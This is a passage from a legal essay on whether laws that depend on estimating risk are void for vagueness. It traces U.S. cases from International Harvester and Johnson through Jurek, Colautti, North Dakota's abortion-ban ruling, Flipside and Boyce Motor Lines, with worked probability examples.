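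Under Kentucky's law, the company has to work out what harvesters would cost if it had never combined with its rivals. It must first remove the combination from the real market, but it is not clear whether it should also remove the cheap materials that the combination made possible. Next it must decide what would have replaced the combination, such as several small firms undercutting one another, or one or two survivors with little reason to compete. Only then can it estimate the price. Here are three possible answers, assuming that material costs rose by 25 percent and labor costs by 27.5 percent.

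| What the company imagines | Materials | Labor | Everything else | "Real value" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs rise and nothing else changes | $50 | $38.25 | $30 | $118.25 |
| The same, but with cheap materials from the subsidiary | $40 | $38.25 | $30 | $108.25 |
| No cheap materials, and competition halves everything else | $50 | $38.25 | $15 | $103.25 |

Under two of these answers, the company has overcharged. Under the other, $112 is less than the real value, which Kentucky's rule, read literally, also forbade. So the company cannot be sure of complying just by cutting its price. Better cost records would not help either, since the rows differ mainly in which market the company imagines. It would also have to redo the estimate whenever conditions changed.

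Holmes thought the two decisions were consistent because the Sherman Act "deals with the actual, not with an imaginary condition". He added that judges had long been deciding similar questions in civil cases and that traders knew the usual practices, so they could fairly easily use common sense to "keep to what is safe". He compared the Act's standard to negligence, where some acts are plainly lawful, some are obviously illegal, and a sharp line drawn in advance would be unjust.

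This contrast is a little overstated. To decide whether the turpentine executives had unduly restricted competition, a jury also had to imagine something, which was how the trade would have gone without their conduct. But a rough idea was enough, and evidence of bribes or sales below cost could help the jury form one. Kentucky's jurors had to decide whether a real price was above or below an imaginary one when the two might differ by a few dollars. Holmes acknowledged that it was "easy to put simple cases" under the Kentucky law, but he said the Court had to judge the law by the complicated case in front of it.

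A law can also be invalid even when it deals with real facts. The price law in *L. Cohen Grocery* applied to prices that grocers had actually charged, and the Court still struck it down.

### A burglar facing deportation

After *Johnson*, one could still argue that the residual clause had failed mainly because of its confusing list of crimes, and that a similar clause without a list would be valid. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a clause in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). The government had tried to deport James Dimaya, a lawful U.S. resident with two California convictions for first-degree burglary, under an immigration law that applies to people convicted of a "crime of violence". Part of that term's definition, section 16(b) of the federal criminal code, covered any felony that "by its nature, involves a substantial risk" of physical force against another person or their property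 during the crime.

Judges used the categorical approach here too, so they had to imagine an ordinary burglary rather than consider either of Dimaya's actual burglaries. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, held that section 16(b) was void because, like the residual clause, it combined an imagined crime with an undefined risk threshold. She wrote that the undefined threshold alone would not have been a problem, since many valid laws have one.

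The government argued that section 16(b) was clearer than the residual clause in three ways. First, it had no list of crimes. Kagan replied that the list's failure to make the residual clause clear did not mean the list had caused the problem. Second, section 16(b) was limited to risks "in the course of committing the offense", which the government took to exclude later events. Kagan thought this made no difference, because the danger of an ordinary crime comes from what happens during it. Third, section 16(b) referred to physical force instead of injury, which the government said spared judges from imagining how somebody might get hurt. But the Court had already defined physical force as force capable of causing pain or injury.

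The government also argued that section 16(b) had caused fewer disagreements among lower courts than the residual clause had. Kagan answered that appeals courts were divided over many crimes, and that the Supreme Court had sent several section 16(b) cases back for judges to reconsider in light of its decisions on the residual clause.

Four justices dissented, including Chief Justice Roberts, who had joined Scalia's opinion in *Johnson*. Justice Gorsuch provided the fifth vote for Kagan's result. He did not join the part of her opinion that rejected a test based on Dimaya's own conduct, and he thought the Court should leave such alternatives for a case where the parties had argued them.

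### "Tell me how it went down"

The government made that argument the following year in *United States v. Davis* (2019), before the U.S. Supreme Court. Maurice Davis and Andre Glover had robbed a series of gas stations in Texas. According to Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, one robber would point a short-barreled shotgun at a female employee while another took cigarettes and demanded money. The spree ended with a car chase in the rain and a crash.

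Federal law adds at least five years to the sentence of anyone who uses or carries a gun during a "crime of violence", and its definition of that term had a risk clause almost identical to section 16(b). The robberies counted as crimes of violence without the clause, because robbery by definition involves force or the threat of it. The conspiracy to commit them did not, so the extra punishment tied to the conspiracy depended on the clause.

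For years, the government had agreed with nearly everyone else that judges should imagine the ordinary case. After the Court struck down the two similar clauses, the government argued instead that juries should assess what the defendant had actually done. Davis and Glover would probably have lost under that test, since they had carried out their plan with a shotgun.

Gorsuch, writing for five justices, agreed that this approach would have avoided the vagueness, and he thought it would be practical here. In *Johnson*, judging real conduct would have meant reconstructing old crimes, and it might have left a judge to find facts that the Constitution reserves for a jury. In a gun case like this one, the jury already has to hear evidence about the current crime, so it could also judge how risky that crime was.

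But he did not think Congress had written such a law. An offense's "nature" is what it normally involves, not what happened on one occasion. The definition used the word "offense" only once, to cover both this clause and the neighboring one on force, where everyone agreed that it meant the crime in general. Dozens of other federal laws also used the phrase "crime of violence", and they relied on one definition or the other apparently at random. On the government's reading, if a defendant had carried armor-piercing ammunition during a violent crime, a jury would consider what he actually did, but if he had carried a gun that could fire it, a judge would have to imagine the ordinary case.

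Gorsuch also refused to save the clause by broadening it. Courts can save a vague law by reading it narrowly, but the government's reading would have extended the penalties to people who commit a normally peaceful felony violently. Nobody had shown him a case where the Court saved a criminal law by expanding its reach. He acknowledged that the reading would have helped some other defendants, whose normally violent crimes had been peaceful.

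Kavanaugh thought the earlier decisions did not apply because they were about past convictions, whereas this law concerned the crime on trial. He wrote that an ordinary person, asked whether a crime had posed a substantial risk of violence, would answer, "Well, tell me how it went down". He cited dozens of state and federal laws that apply a risk standard to a defendant's conduct. He also cited *Welch v. United States*, decided a year after *Johnson*, in which Justice Kennedy wrote that *Johnson* "cast no doubt" on such laws.

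Gorsuch replied that most of the laws on Kavanaugh's list punish whoever "creates" a substantial risk or acts in circumstances that create one, and that none refers to an offense that involves a risk "by its nature". He took the list as proof that legislators know how to write a law about real conduct. He suggested that Congress could do so here by covering any felony that "based on the facts underlying the offense, involved a substantial risk" of force.

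The justices in *Davis* disagreed about what the clause meant, but none questioned laws under which a jury judges the risk of the defendant's own acts. No such law was before them, so their agreement is weaker than a ruling. It is still good evidence of how they would rule, because Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both relied on the validity of such laws, even though they reached opposite results.

However, another passage in Gorsuch's opinion suggests that the risk of real conduct can also be hard to assess. The government had assured the Court that selling counterfeit handbags while carrying a gun would not be a crime of violence under its approach. Gorsuch asked how jurors could know that, since the seller might face angry customers, rival sellers or the police, and presumably knew the risks when he decided to arm himself. Jurors could hear everything that happened during the sale and still have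 no good way to estimate what might have happened. Gorsuch used the example to argue about what Congress meant, but it also weakens his statement that the approach would have avoided the vagueness.

Federal appeals courts had already divided over the clause in six rulings from 2018 and 2019 that Gorsuch listed. The Fourth, Tenth and District of Columbia Circuits held that it was vague, and the First, Second and Eleventh Circuits disagreed. In *United States v. Simms*, the Fourth Circuit declined to burden jurors with "such an ill-defined inquiry". Some judges may therefore doubt a risk standard even if a jury applies it to real events, though the *Simms* judges were considering one awkwardly worded clause and did not question the many laws against creating a substantial risk.

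Even a law about the crime on trial can require someone to imagine an ordinary case. Suppose a state treats an accidental death during a felony as murder if the felony is dangerous to life in the abstract. A man makes illegal drugs in his kitchen, and a fire kills his neighbor. If the judge has to decide how dangerous illegal drug-making usually is, the law has the same problem as the clause in *Johnson*. The jury could instead consider how dangerous this man's kitchen was. Or the judge could ask whether anyone could commit the felony, as the statute defines it, without endangering life. That question doesn't require an estimate, but few felonies would count as dangerous under it, because a careful person can commit most of them safely. In *Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court objected that the residual clause did not tie risk to "real-world facts or statutory elements" (the parts of a crime's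 legal definition), which suggests that either would be an acceptable basis.

### An empty road, a heater and a tank

A drunk man drives ten miles home on a country road at three in the morning and meets nobody. Prosecutors charge him with reckless endangerment. If the jury takes everything that happened into account, the risk to others was zero, because nobody else was there. The same is true of the man who shot at bottles on his fence, if the footpath behind it was empty. Jurors who knew every fact would find no risk in any case where nobody got hurt. So to judge the risk of real conduct, they have to ignore some of the real facts, such as how things turned out.

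The passage on homicide in *Nash* suggests estimating the risk from the facts the driver knew. He knew the road, the hour and how much he had drunk, but not that the road would be empty. Suppose one such trip in four meets another car, and one meeting in a thousand ends in a crash. The risk is then 1 in 4,000. On a busy street where he would meet 50 cars, it would be about 1 in 20. The jurors might argue about whether the smaller risk is substantial, but Holmes accepted that kind of uncertainty. They would not have to consider how drunk people usually drive, as the justices did in *Begay* when deciding whether drunk driving was a violent felony. Legislatures mostly avoid even estimating the risk of a particular trip by forbidding people to drive with more than a certain amount of alcohol in their blood.

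A defective product is more complicated. Suppose a company has sold 50,000 electric heaters, none of which has started a fire, and its engineers discover that the switch sticks in 1 heater out of 200. The danger depends on whether owners put the heater in a bare room or beside a curtain. If one stuck switch in 50 starts a fire, each heater has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one, but the company should expect about five fires in total, and the chance of at least one is over 99 percent. A law against selling products that create a "substantial risk" of fire might apply to the 50,000 sales together but not to any single sale.

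The company also has to think about typical owners, who are a bit like the typical burglars in *Johnson*. But it can ask its customers where they put their heaters and look at how often similar heaters have caused fires. The legislature could remove the other uncertainty by stating whether the risk is per heater or for the whole model. I expect such a law to survive, and the company's best argument would be that the wording left this unclear.

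The last example is a factory that stores ammonia in a tank half a mile from a school. Nothing has leaked, but a state law forbids storing chemicals in a way that creates a grave risk of death. Suppose corrosion causes a leak in one year out of 1,000, the wind blows toward the school a quarter of the time, and pupils are there a fifth of the time. The risk of gas reaching pupils is then 1 in 20,000 a year. Sabotage could also cause a leak. A one-in-a-million chance of sabotage each year would hardly change the total risk, but a one-in-a-hundred chance would raise it to about 1 in 1,800, eleven times as high. An inspector can measure how thin the tank's walls are, but evidence about saboteurs is much harder to find.

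The tank is real, but as with the short-barreled shotgun in *Johnson*, it is unclear how remote a danger can be and still count. If courts excluded dangers that depend on someone's later decision, as Justice Thomas did with the shotgun, they would count corrosion but probably not sabotage. If the law does not address this, the factory's owner cannot know whether to buy thicker steel or hire guards. A court would probably still refuse to strike down the whole law, since most cases would involve rust and maintenance. But an owner with a sound tank, prosecuted only because of what a saboteur might do, would have a much stronger claim that the law was vague as applied to him.

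### When imagination is acceptable

Every judgment of risk involves imagining events that may never happen. The valid laws require a jury to imagine only the consequences of real conduct. A jury considering the man with the rifle begins with the shots he fired and imagines what they might have hit. Under the residual clause, a judge had to imagine the crime as well as its consequences. Evidence can correct a jury that is wrong about how busy the path was, but it could not correct either of two judges who pictured different burglaries, because neither was describing anything that had happened.

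This explains *Johnson*, *Dimaya* and *Davis* well but does not fully explain the counterfeit handbags or the tank, where the starting facts are real but the estimate can still be a guess. Holmes's practical reasons are more useful for those cases.

One of them was that people could keep to what was safe. The drunk man could have taken a taxi, and the heater company can replace its switches. International Harvester could not be sure that any price was legal. The company could have broken up, but Holmes thought that was too much to ask, because "if business is to go on, men must unite to do it". The lack of a clearly legal option matters most for activities that the legislature wants to continue, such as selling farm machinery or storing ammonia. It matters much less for someone like Samuel Johnson, who only had to stop committing felonies to avoid the longer sentence. His complaint about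 fair notice is therefore weaker than International Harvester's, and the better reason for the result in his case is that judges were making arbitrary decisions.

Holmes also relied on experience. The Sherman Act drew on many earlier decisions about unfair trade, and his homicide examples drew on what everybody knows about danger. A risk standard can still cover new dangers. Cars were fairly new in 1913, but Holmes assumed that jurors could judge a man who drove one into a crowd, presumably because they knew what happens when something heavy and fast hits people. Jurors have less to go on when a danger does not resemble anything they know, even if the defendant's conduct is real and every fact about it is in evidence.

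## Forecasts on which experts disagree

When jurors know little about a danger, lawyers can call experts, but the experts may disagree or may all say that nobody can reliably predict the outcome. Seven years before *Johnson*, Justice Scalia gave a test for deciding whether such uncertainty makes a law vague.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Williams* (2008) concerned a federal crime of offering or requesting child pornography, with a sentence of 5 to 20 years. The crime covered promoting material in a way that reflected a belief that it was child pornography, or that was intended to make someone else believe it was. A federal appeals court had found this wording too vague, partly because it feared prosecutors could charge a proud grandparent who emailed a photo of sleeping toddlers under a careless title.

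Scalia replied that no reasonable jury would convict the grandparent without more evidence. He added that people can imagine close cases under virtually any law, and that courts deal with them by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. He distinguished a fact that is hard to prove from "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is", a distinction Justice Kennedy later repeated in the broadcasting case. Whether a person held a belief is a definite fact, even if a jury struggles to establish it. By contrast, the Court had struck down laws against "annoying" or "indecent" conduct because those words called for "wholly subjective judgments", with no definition, context or settled legal meaning to guide them.

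### What would make a probability true?

Suppose a doctor says that a pregnant patient has a 20 percent chance of severe bleeding within a week. Whether or not she bleeds, the outcome will not show whether 20 percent was right. Anyone can check a claim about a coin by tossing it many times, but this patient goes through this week only once.

One way to give the number a meaning is to count similar patients. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with her condition, and 100 of them bled severely. Of the 200 who, like her, had also had an earlier operation, 40 bled severely. Of the 10 in that group who were also her age, 4 did. Her chance is then 10, 20 or 40 percent, depending on the group, and each figure is accurate for its group. The smallest group resembles her most, but 4 cases out of 10 are consistent with a true rate of about 12 to 74 percent. More records would narrow that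 range, but the doctor would still have to choose a group.

A law can avoid the choice by depending on what the doctor honestly believed, which is the sort of question that Scalia considered true or false. It can also depend on what a competent doctor would have estimated from the available facts, which gives a range rather than a single number. If competent doctors would all estimate between 10 and 40 percent, a law that applies above 5 percent clearly covers this patient, but it is unclear whether a law that applies above 25 percent does. A law that requires only a "serious" risk gives her doctor no definite threshold to compare with the range.

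If a law specifies whose estimate of a probability counts and how high that estimate must be, the probability resembles a fact that is hard to prove. Otherwise, it is closer to an undefined fact, but courts have upheld several laws that left at least one of those points open.

### Predicting a person's next crime

Texas juries deciding whether to sentence a murderer to death in the 1970s had to say whether there was "a probability" that he would commit violent crimes and so remain "a continuing threat to society". In *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), the prisoner argued that nobody can predict future behavior and that the question was too vague to mean anything. The Supreme Court upheld the law. The three justices whose joint opinion decided the case agreed that such predictions are difficult, but pointed out that judges make them when they set bail or choose a sentence, and parole boards make them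 when they release prisoners. They thought it essential that the jury have all the relevant information about the defendant.

This answered the complaint about difficulty better than the complaint about vagueness. Texas did not tell jurors how likely the violence had to be. The state had to prove its case on this question beyond a reasonable doubt, but that standard set only how sure jurors had to be. A juror can be completely certain that a man has a 10 percent chance of attacking someone.

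The Court considered the accuracy of such forecasts in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). Thomas Barefoot had murdered a Texas police officer. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him told the jury that he would be violent again, and one put the chance at 100 percent. The American Psychiatric Association told the justices that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two-thirds of the time. Justice White, writing for the majority, still allowed the testimony. He noted that the association had claimed only that psychiatrists were usually wrong, not always, and he trusted opposing experts and cross-examination to expose bad predictions. The ruling concerned what evidence a jury may hear, not vagueness.

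The association's figure badly undermined a witness who claimed certainty, but it does not show that the jury gave the wrong answer. If psychiatrists are wrong about two-thirds of the people they call dangerous, a man who resembles those people has about a 33 percent chance of further violence, which could well be "a probability" in the ordinary sense. Better studies of psychiatrists' predictions might have moved that estimate to 20 or 50 percent, but the jury would still not have known whether that was enough.

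In *Schall v. Martin* (1984), the Court considered a New York law that let judges detain a child accused of a crime for up to 17 days if there was a "serious risk" that the child might commit another offense before the next court date. The trial court had found that even trained criminologists could not reliably predict which children would commit violent crimes. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, relied on *Jurek* and saw no legal obstacle to making such predictions.

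A more recent case concerned the No Fly List, which names people the federal government bars from flights to, from, within or over the United States. The list had about 81,000 names in June 2016, about 1,000 of them U.S. citizens or legal residents, according to government figures quoted by the ACLU, which represented the plaintiffs. A center run by the FBI adds a person when it has "reasonable suspicion" that he poses a threat of committing certain kinds of terrorism. Four citizens on the list argued that this standard was too vague.

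Judge Raymond Fisher rejected their claim in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), writing for the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Citing *Jurek*, *Schall* and *Johnson*, he wrote that a rule is not vague merely because officials have to predict a crime. He also relied on *Schall* to conclude that the rule did not have to list the factors officials should consider. The government alleged that one or more of the men had trained with militant groups abroad, financed terrorists or advocated terrorist violence. Fisher thought the criteria were reasonably clear for conduct of that kind, but stressed that the men disputed the allegations and had not been charged or convicted. The court also did not regard placement on the list as a criminal penalty, Law & Crime reported.

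Fisher decided only the as-applied challenges and declined to consider whether the criteria were vague in general. The "reasonable suspicion" standard sets how much evidence an analyst needs, but the criteria don't specify how likely an attack must be for someone to count as a "threat." Suppose one person in 1,000 on the list would otherwise have attacked someone. The list would then have stopped about 81 attackers in 2016 and grounded nearly 81,000 harmless people, and the criteria don't specify whether that forecast is good enough.

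The fourth man had the strongest complaint about notice. The government told him only that it had concerns about the "nature and purpose" of his 2010 trip to Yemen, and it gave the court its other reasons in secret. The procedure for challenging a listing did offer some protection against bad forecasts. After a trial judge ruled in 2014 that the earlier procedure was unlawful, the government adopted a new one and told several of the original ten plaintiffs that they were not on the list. But a chance to correct a mistake afterward does not help a traveler who wants to know in advance which trips to avoid.

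### When a fetus "may be viable"

The Pennsylvania statute of 1974 at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979) required a private person, the doctor, to make the forecast. Before an abortion, the doctor had to determine that the fetus was not viable, meaning that it could not survive outside the womb even with artificial help. If the fetus was viable, or if there was "sufficient reason to believe that the fetus may be viable", the doctor had to use the method most likely to let it survive, unless the patient's life or health required a different one. A doctor who failed to do so faced the same civil or criminal liability as if the fetus had been a child the patient intended to bear.

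Six of the nine justices found the law void for vagueness. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that it was unclear whether "sufficient reason" meant reason in the doctor's own judgment or in somebody else's, and how a fetus that "may be viable" differed from one that "is viable". The law could also punish a doctor who was not at fault, which the Court found especially dangerous because estimates of viability were so uncertain. It called the law little more than a trap for those who act in good faith. The Court also faulted the law for not saying whether a doctor had to accept more danger to the patient to give the fetus a better chance of surviving.

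Blackmun did not object to likelihoods in general, since he defined viability in the same opinion as "a reasonable likelihood" of sustained survival, in the judgment of the attending doctor on the facts of the case. Pennsylvania had added a second, looser estimate with the phrase "may be viable." If a reasonable likelihood means at least 30 percent, that phrase could refer to a fetus with a 10 percent chance of survival, or to one whose chance the doctor cannot place above or below 30 percent. A doctor who read the phrase the first way would use the special method in many cases where a doctor who read it the second way would not.

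Legislatures can often avoid such problems by replacing the forecast with something measurable, as they did with blood alcohol for drunk drivers. The Supreme Court had ruled this out for fetal viability. In 1976 it refused to require states to set viability at a certain number of weeks, and in *Colautti* it added that neither legislatures nor courts could make weeks of pregnancy, fetal weight or any other single factor decisive, reasoning that the point of viability differs from one pregnancy to another. A cutoff in weeks would have given doctors better notice but would have been wrong about some fetuses.

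### North Dakota's "serious health risk"

Similar disputes returned after the Supreme Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) that the U.S. Constitution does not protect abortion. Several states now ban abortion except in dangerous pregnancies, so a doctor may have to estimate the danger to know whether treating the patient is a crime.

In *Access Independent Health Services, Inc. v. Wrigley* (2025), the North Dakota Supreme Court considered a state abortion ban. A doctor who breaks it commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and may lose her license. The ban does not apply to an abortion "deemed necessary based on reasonable medical judgment" and intended to prevent the patient's death or a "serious health risk". The statute defines that risk as a condition that makes an abortion necessary to prevent "substantial physical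 impairment of a major bodily function", and it excludes psychological conditions. A medical judgment is reasonable if a reasonably prudent doctor who knew the case and the possible treatments would make it.

A trial judge struck down North Dakota's abortion ban in September 2024, and in January 2025 the state's Supreme Court refused to suspend his ruling, according to the American Health Law Association's *North Dakota Supreme Court Won’t Stay Ruling Striking Down State Abortion Ban* (2025). In November 2025, three of the five judges who heard the appeal agreed with him that the law was vague. But the state constitution requires at least four votes to declare a statute unconstitutional, so the ban took effect again.

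Justice Daniel Crothers, writing for the three, relied only on facts presented by the state and its witnesses. Dr. Jerry Obritsch, an obstetrician, described placenta previa, in which the placenta attaches low in the womb and may tear away. He said massive bleeding could begin "minutes to hours to days to weeks" after the diagnosis, and doctors could not predict when. Once the bleeding starts, surgeons have only minutes to save the patient.

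Lawyers then asked the state's doctors how likely harm had to be before a risk was serious. One answered, "I can't put a number on that", even when the lawyer suggested a 50 percent chance of death. Another described risk as a continuum and could not say where on it a condition became serious. Obritsch replied that what is serious for one patient may not be for another. The witnesses also disagreed about whether the law allowed an abortion for a mental health disorder that endangered the patient's life, and about whether medicine distinguishes major bodily functions from minor ones. The standard is objective, so a doctor who acts honestly can still be guilty. But Obritsch and an emergency doctor thought the standard was the treating doctor's own judgment, and a family doctor thought only a malicious doctor could violate it.

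Under the test in *Williams*, some of these disagreements are stronger evidence of vagueness than others. Nobody can know beforehand when a hemorrhage will happen, but that alone does not make the law vague. The witnesses' mistake about whose judgment matters is also weak evidence, because the statute specifies whose it is and a lawyer could have told them. So is the dispute over mental health, which the statute expressly excludes. The best evidence for Crothers is that none of these doctors could say how much risk was enough, because that is a gap in the law rather than in their medical knowledge or their reading of the statute.

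Justice Jerod Tufte, writing for the other two justices, thought the dispute rested on hypothetical patients lawyers had invented. He pointed out that the state's courts had upheld the phrase "serious bodily injury", and that self-defense also depends on whether force was necessary and reasonable, which doesn't make the crime of assault vague. He distinguished a serious danger from an imminent one. A person with early cancer may have no impaired function yet, but any reasonable doctor would see a serious risk. In Tufte's reading, the question is whether a reasonable doctor would find "a probability as opposed to a mere possibility" that the abortion would prevent serious injury. Oklahoma's highest court had made a similar distinction in 2023 when describing the right to an abortion under that state's constitution.

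Tufte is right that expert disagreement about invented cases proves little by itself, since lawyers could produce it for almost any law. Jurors cannot put a number on reasonable doubt either. But his threshold leaves a large gap between a mere possibility of death and a probable one. If a patient has a 15 percent chance of dying unless she has an abortion, her risk is far more than a mere possibility, yet most people would not call her death probable. A doctor who asked Tufte's question about her would still not know whether performing the abortion was a crime.

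### Honest mistakes

Crothers was especially troubled that the law attached felony penalties to an objective standard. He compared it with a law that a federal appeals court had upheld in *Karlin v. Foust* (1999), which also judged doctors by what was reasonable but carried civil penalties. Doctors already face that standard in malpractice suits. The Idaho Supreme Court had upheld a criminal abortion law in 2023 because it relied on the doctor's own "good faith medical judgment" and the facts the doctor knew at the time.

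North Dakota had also treated honest mistakes differently elsewhere in its criminal law. Since 1907 its courts have judged self-defense from the defendant's point of view, and a person who reasonably but wrongly believes that force is necessary has an excuse. Crothers concluded that a doctor who sincerely but mistakenly believed that ending a pregnancy would save the patient might be innocent under the law of defending others but guilty under the abortion law.

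Crothers had a harder time with his own court's earlier decisions, which had upheld laws against negligent homicide and reckless endangerment. Under both laws, a person can go to prison for badly misjudging a danger. Crothers replied that those crimes require proof of negligence or recklessness, while an abortion is a crime however competently the doctor performs it. This is not entirely convincing, because a doctor who falls outside the exception has, by definition, either not intended to protect the patient or made a judgment about necessity that no reasonable doctor would have made, which looks a good deal like negligence.

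The reply is stronger if reasonable doctors can disagree and jurors might later side with one of them. Texas's highest court addressed that worry in *State v. Zurawski* (2024), a suit by doctors and women who had suffered dangerous pregnancies. The Texas exception uses nearly the same standard of "reasonable medical judgment". The court held that the exception does not require every doctor to reach the same conclusion, and that a doctor need not wait until the danger is imminent. Read this way, the exception protects any estimate within the range that competent doctors would give, so a prosecutor could not win just by finding an expert who gave a lower estimate. The case mainly concerned how to interpret the exception, so it is only indirect evidence about vagueness.

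The two sides in North Dakota also disagreed about how much of *Colautti* survives *Dobbs*. Crothers wrote that *Dobbs* had ended *Colautti*'s result but not its reasoning. Tufte thought *Dobbs* had overruled *Colautti*, which he considered one of the abortion cases that had distorted other areas of law. Part of *Colautti* is surely gone, since Blackmun measured Pennsylvania's law against a definition of viability that came from the old abortion right. But Crothers seems to be correct about Blackmun's objection to punishing a blameless doctor for an uncertain estimate, because that objection does not depend on the abortion right. It is less clear how strictly the U.S. Supreme Court would have read the statute if it had not thought the Constitution protected the doctor's decision.

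### Who has to make the forecast

| Case | Words of the law | Who makes the forecast | What follows from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jurek* | "a probability" of violent crimes | Jury | Death sentence | Upheld |
| *Schall* | "serious risk" of a new offense | Judge | Up to 17 days' detention | Upheld |
| *Kashem* | "reasonable suspicion" of a terrorist threat | Federal officials | Ban on flying | Upheld for these plaintiffs |
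| *Colautti* | "sufficient reason to believe" the fetus "may be viable" | Doctor, before acting | Possible criminal liability without fault | Void |
| *Wrigley* | "serious health risk" | Doctor, before acting | Up to five years in prison | Three of five judges found it vague, but the ban stands |

In the cases the government won, an official made the prediction, and the people affected could obey the law without estimating anything. Jurek could obey it by not committing murder, whatever a jury might later predict about his future. A doctor in Pennsylvania or North Dakota had to make the estimate herself before treating the patient, and could go to prison if a jury disagreed with it. Lack of fair notice is therefore a much stronger objection in the doctors' cases. When an official makes the forecast, the main concern is arbitrary enforcement, and courts have generally accepted hearings and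 evidence about the individual as an answer to it.

The doctors also had a constitutional argument that the others mostly lacked. Judges demand more clarity from a law that may deter people from exercising a protected right, and Crothers relied on an earlier holding that North Dakota's constitution protects an abortion needed to preserve the patient's life or health. The two explanations cannot be fully separated in these cases, because everyone who had to make a forecast was a doctor providing abortions. *Karlin* suggests that the subject of abortion was not decisive by itself, because the law there survived when the penalties were only civil.

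Ordinary negligence laws are also difficult to reconcile with the first explanation, because they require a driver to estimate danger before he acts, yet courts uphold them. The difference seems to be that the driver can keep to what is safe by slowing down, as Justice Holmes expected people to do. A doctor treating placenta previa has no such option, because she risks prison if she acts too early and the patient's death if she waits too long. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, proposes asking whether a person could comply with a law at all instead of whether it is vague. That test fits the doctor only partly, because she can always comply with the ban by refusing to operate, but the patient might then die, which no legislature in these cases claimed to want.

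*Jurek* is the hardest case to explain. Neither Jurek nor Samuel Johnson had to make a forecast, yet the Supreme Court struck down the clause that lengthened Johnson's sentence and upheld the Texas law. Texas's question to the jury had an undefined threshold, like the clause in *Johnson*, and *Barefoot* showed how unreliable the answers could be. The consequence in *Jurek*, a death sentence, was also more severe. The remaining difference is that the jury in *Jurek* considered a real man rather than an imagined crime. Jurors could hear about his record and character, but they could not learn from that evidence how large "a probability" had to be.

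Justice Kagan's view in *Dimaya* that an undefined threshold alone does not make a law void supports the result. But she was discussing laws that require judging how risky someone's past conduct was, while the Texas jury had to predict what a man would do in the coming years. The joint opinion in *Jurek* reasoned that courts make such predictions all the time. That is a good argument that the justices will not forbid them, but a much weaker argument that jurors who make them are all answering the same question.

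## Knowledge requirements, civil penalties and specialist industries

Most people who estimate risks for a living are in an easier position than a doctor who faces prison for a medical judgment. A company that sells appliances or runs hotels usually has lawyers, accident records and an agency it can ask for advice, and a wrong estimate often leads to a financial penalty rather than prison. Courts consider these differences when deciding how much vagueness to tolerate.

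### A shop that sold pipes

The standard list of these differences comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). In 1978 the Illinois village of Hoffman Estates began requiring a license to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A license cost $150, and the shop had to record every buyer's name and address for the police to inspect. Each day of selling without a license could bring a fine of $10 to $500. The Flipside store sold records, jewelry, pipes and a mirror with the word "Cocaine" painted on it.

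The owner asked the village attorney which items needed a license, and the attorney advised him to clear one section of the store "for his protection". He did, and the store then sued. A federal appeals court found the ordinance vague. It worried, for example, about a shop that displayed paper clips next to *Rolling Stone* magazine.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Court, disagreed. Courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation because it tends to cover a narrow subject, and because businesses have to plan carefully and can be expected to read the law first. A business may also be able to ask the agency that enforces a rule what it means. Civil penalties do less damage than criminal ones if a rule turns out to be unclear. A scienter requirement (proof that the person knew or intended what made the conduct unlawful) can also reduce vagueness, especially when the concern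 is whether people had fair notice that their conduct was illegal. Marshall thought that perhaps the most important factor was whether a law might discourage people from using constitutional rights such as free speech, which would call for a stricter test.

Most of these factors favored the village. Anyone could petition it for a rule interpreting the ordinance, but Flipside sued instead. The words "marketed for use" implied intent, because a shopkeeper is unlikely to market a pipe for smoking marijuana by accident. The penalties were nominally civil, but the village's lawyer conceded that the ordinance was "quasi-criminal", and few shops would want to register as sellers of drug equipment.

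Marshall therefore applied the stricter test, and Flipside still lost because the ordinance plainly covered what it did. It sold roach clips, which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette, and displayed a book called *The Pleasures of Cocaine* close to its pipes. The list of factors has been influential, but the Court did not need a lenient test to decide the case.

The Court also did not say how much weight each factor carries. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* calls the factors "blunt categorizations". They cannot all be decisive, since the Court struck down the laws on harvesters, sugar and Oklahoma wages even though they regulated businesses. Those laws carried criminal penalties, but so did the Sherman Act, which the Court upheld.

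Marshall acknowledged the danger of arbitrary enforcement. The village attorney who drafted the ordinance, the village president and the police chief were confused about which items it covered, and the village relied heavily on police officers' "judgment". But Marshall wrote that the main question about a business regulation is whether it gives fair warning, and that a shop suing before anyone had enforced the ordinance could not show that officials had abused it.

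A year later, in *Kolender*, the Court reversed *Flipside*'s ranking and treated arbitrary enforcement as a greater concern than notice. The two opinions are easier to reconcile if the ranking depends on what the law regulates and when the lawsuit is brought. Police had repeatedly stopped Edward Lawson before he sued, while Flipside sued before anyone had fined it. A company that challenges a new regulation before it is enforced is in Flipside's position and will have to argue mainly about notice, where its lawyers and its ability to ask the agency for clarification count against it.

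### Carbon bisulphide in the Holland Tunnel

Carbon bisulphide is a dangerous, flammable liquid. A trucking company, Boyce Motor Lines, sent three loads of it through the Holland Tunnel, under the Hudson River, on the way from Cascade Mills, New York, to Brooklyn. The third load exploded in the tunnel and injured about sixty people.

Prosecutors charged the company over all three trips. A federal regulation required drivers carrying such cargo to avoid tunnels, crowded roads, streetcar tracks, viaducts and dangerous crossings "so far as practicable". Anyone who knowingly violated it could be imprisoned for up to a year, or ten years if somebody was hurt. The trial judge dismissed the charges because he thought the regulation left guilt to guesswork.

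The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the prosecution to go ahead in *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952). Justice Tom Clark noted that the regulation's wording had taken more than three years of study and several drafts, and that trucking companies had commented on the drafts. He also relied on the word "knowingly". The government would have to prove that a commercially practicable and appreciably safer route existed, and that the company either knew about it and chose the tunnel anyway or willfully failed to look for one.

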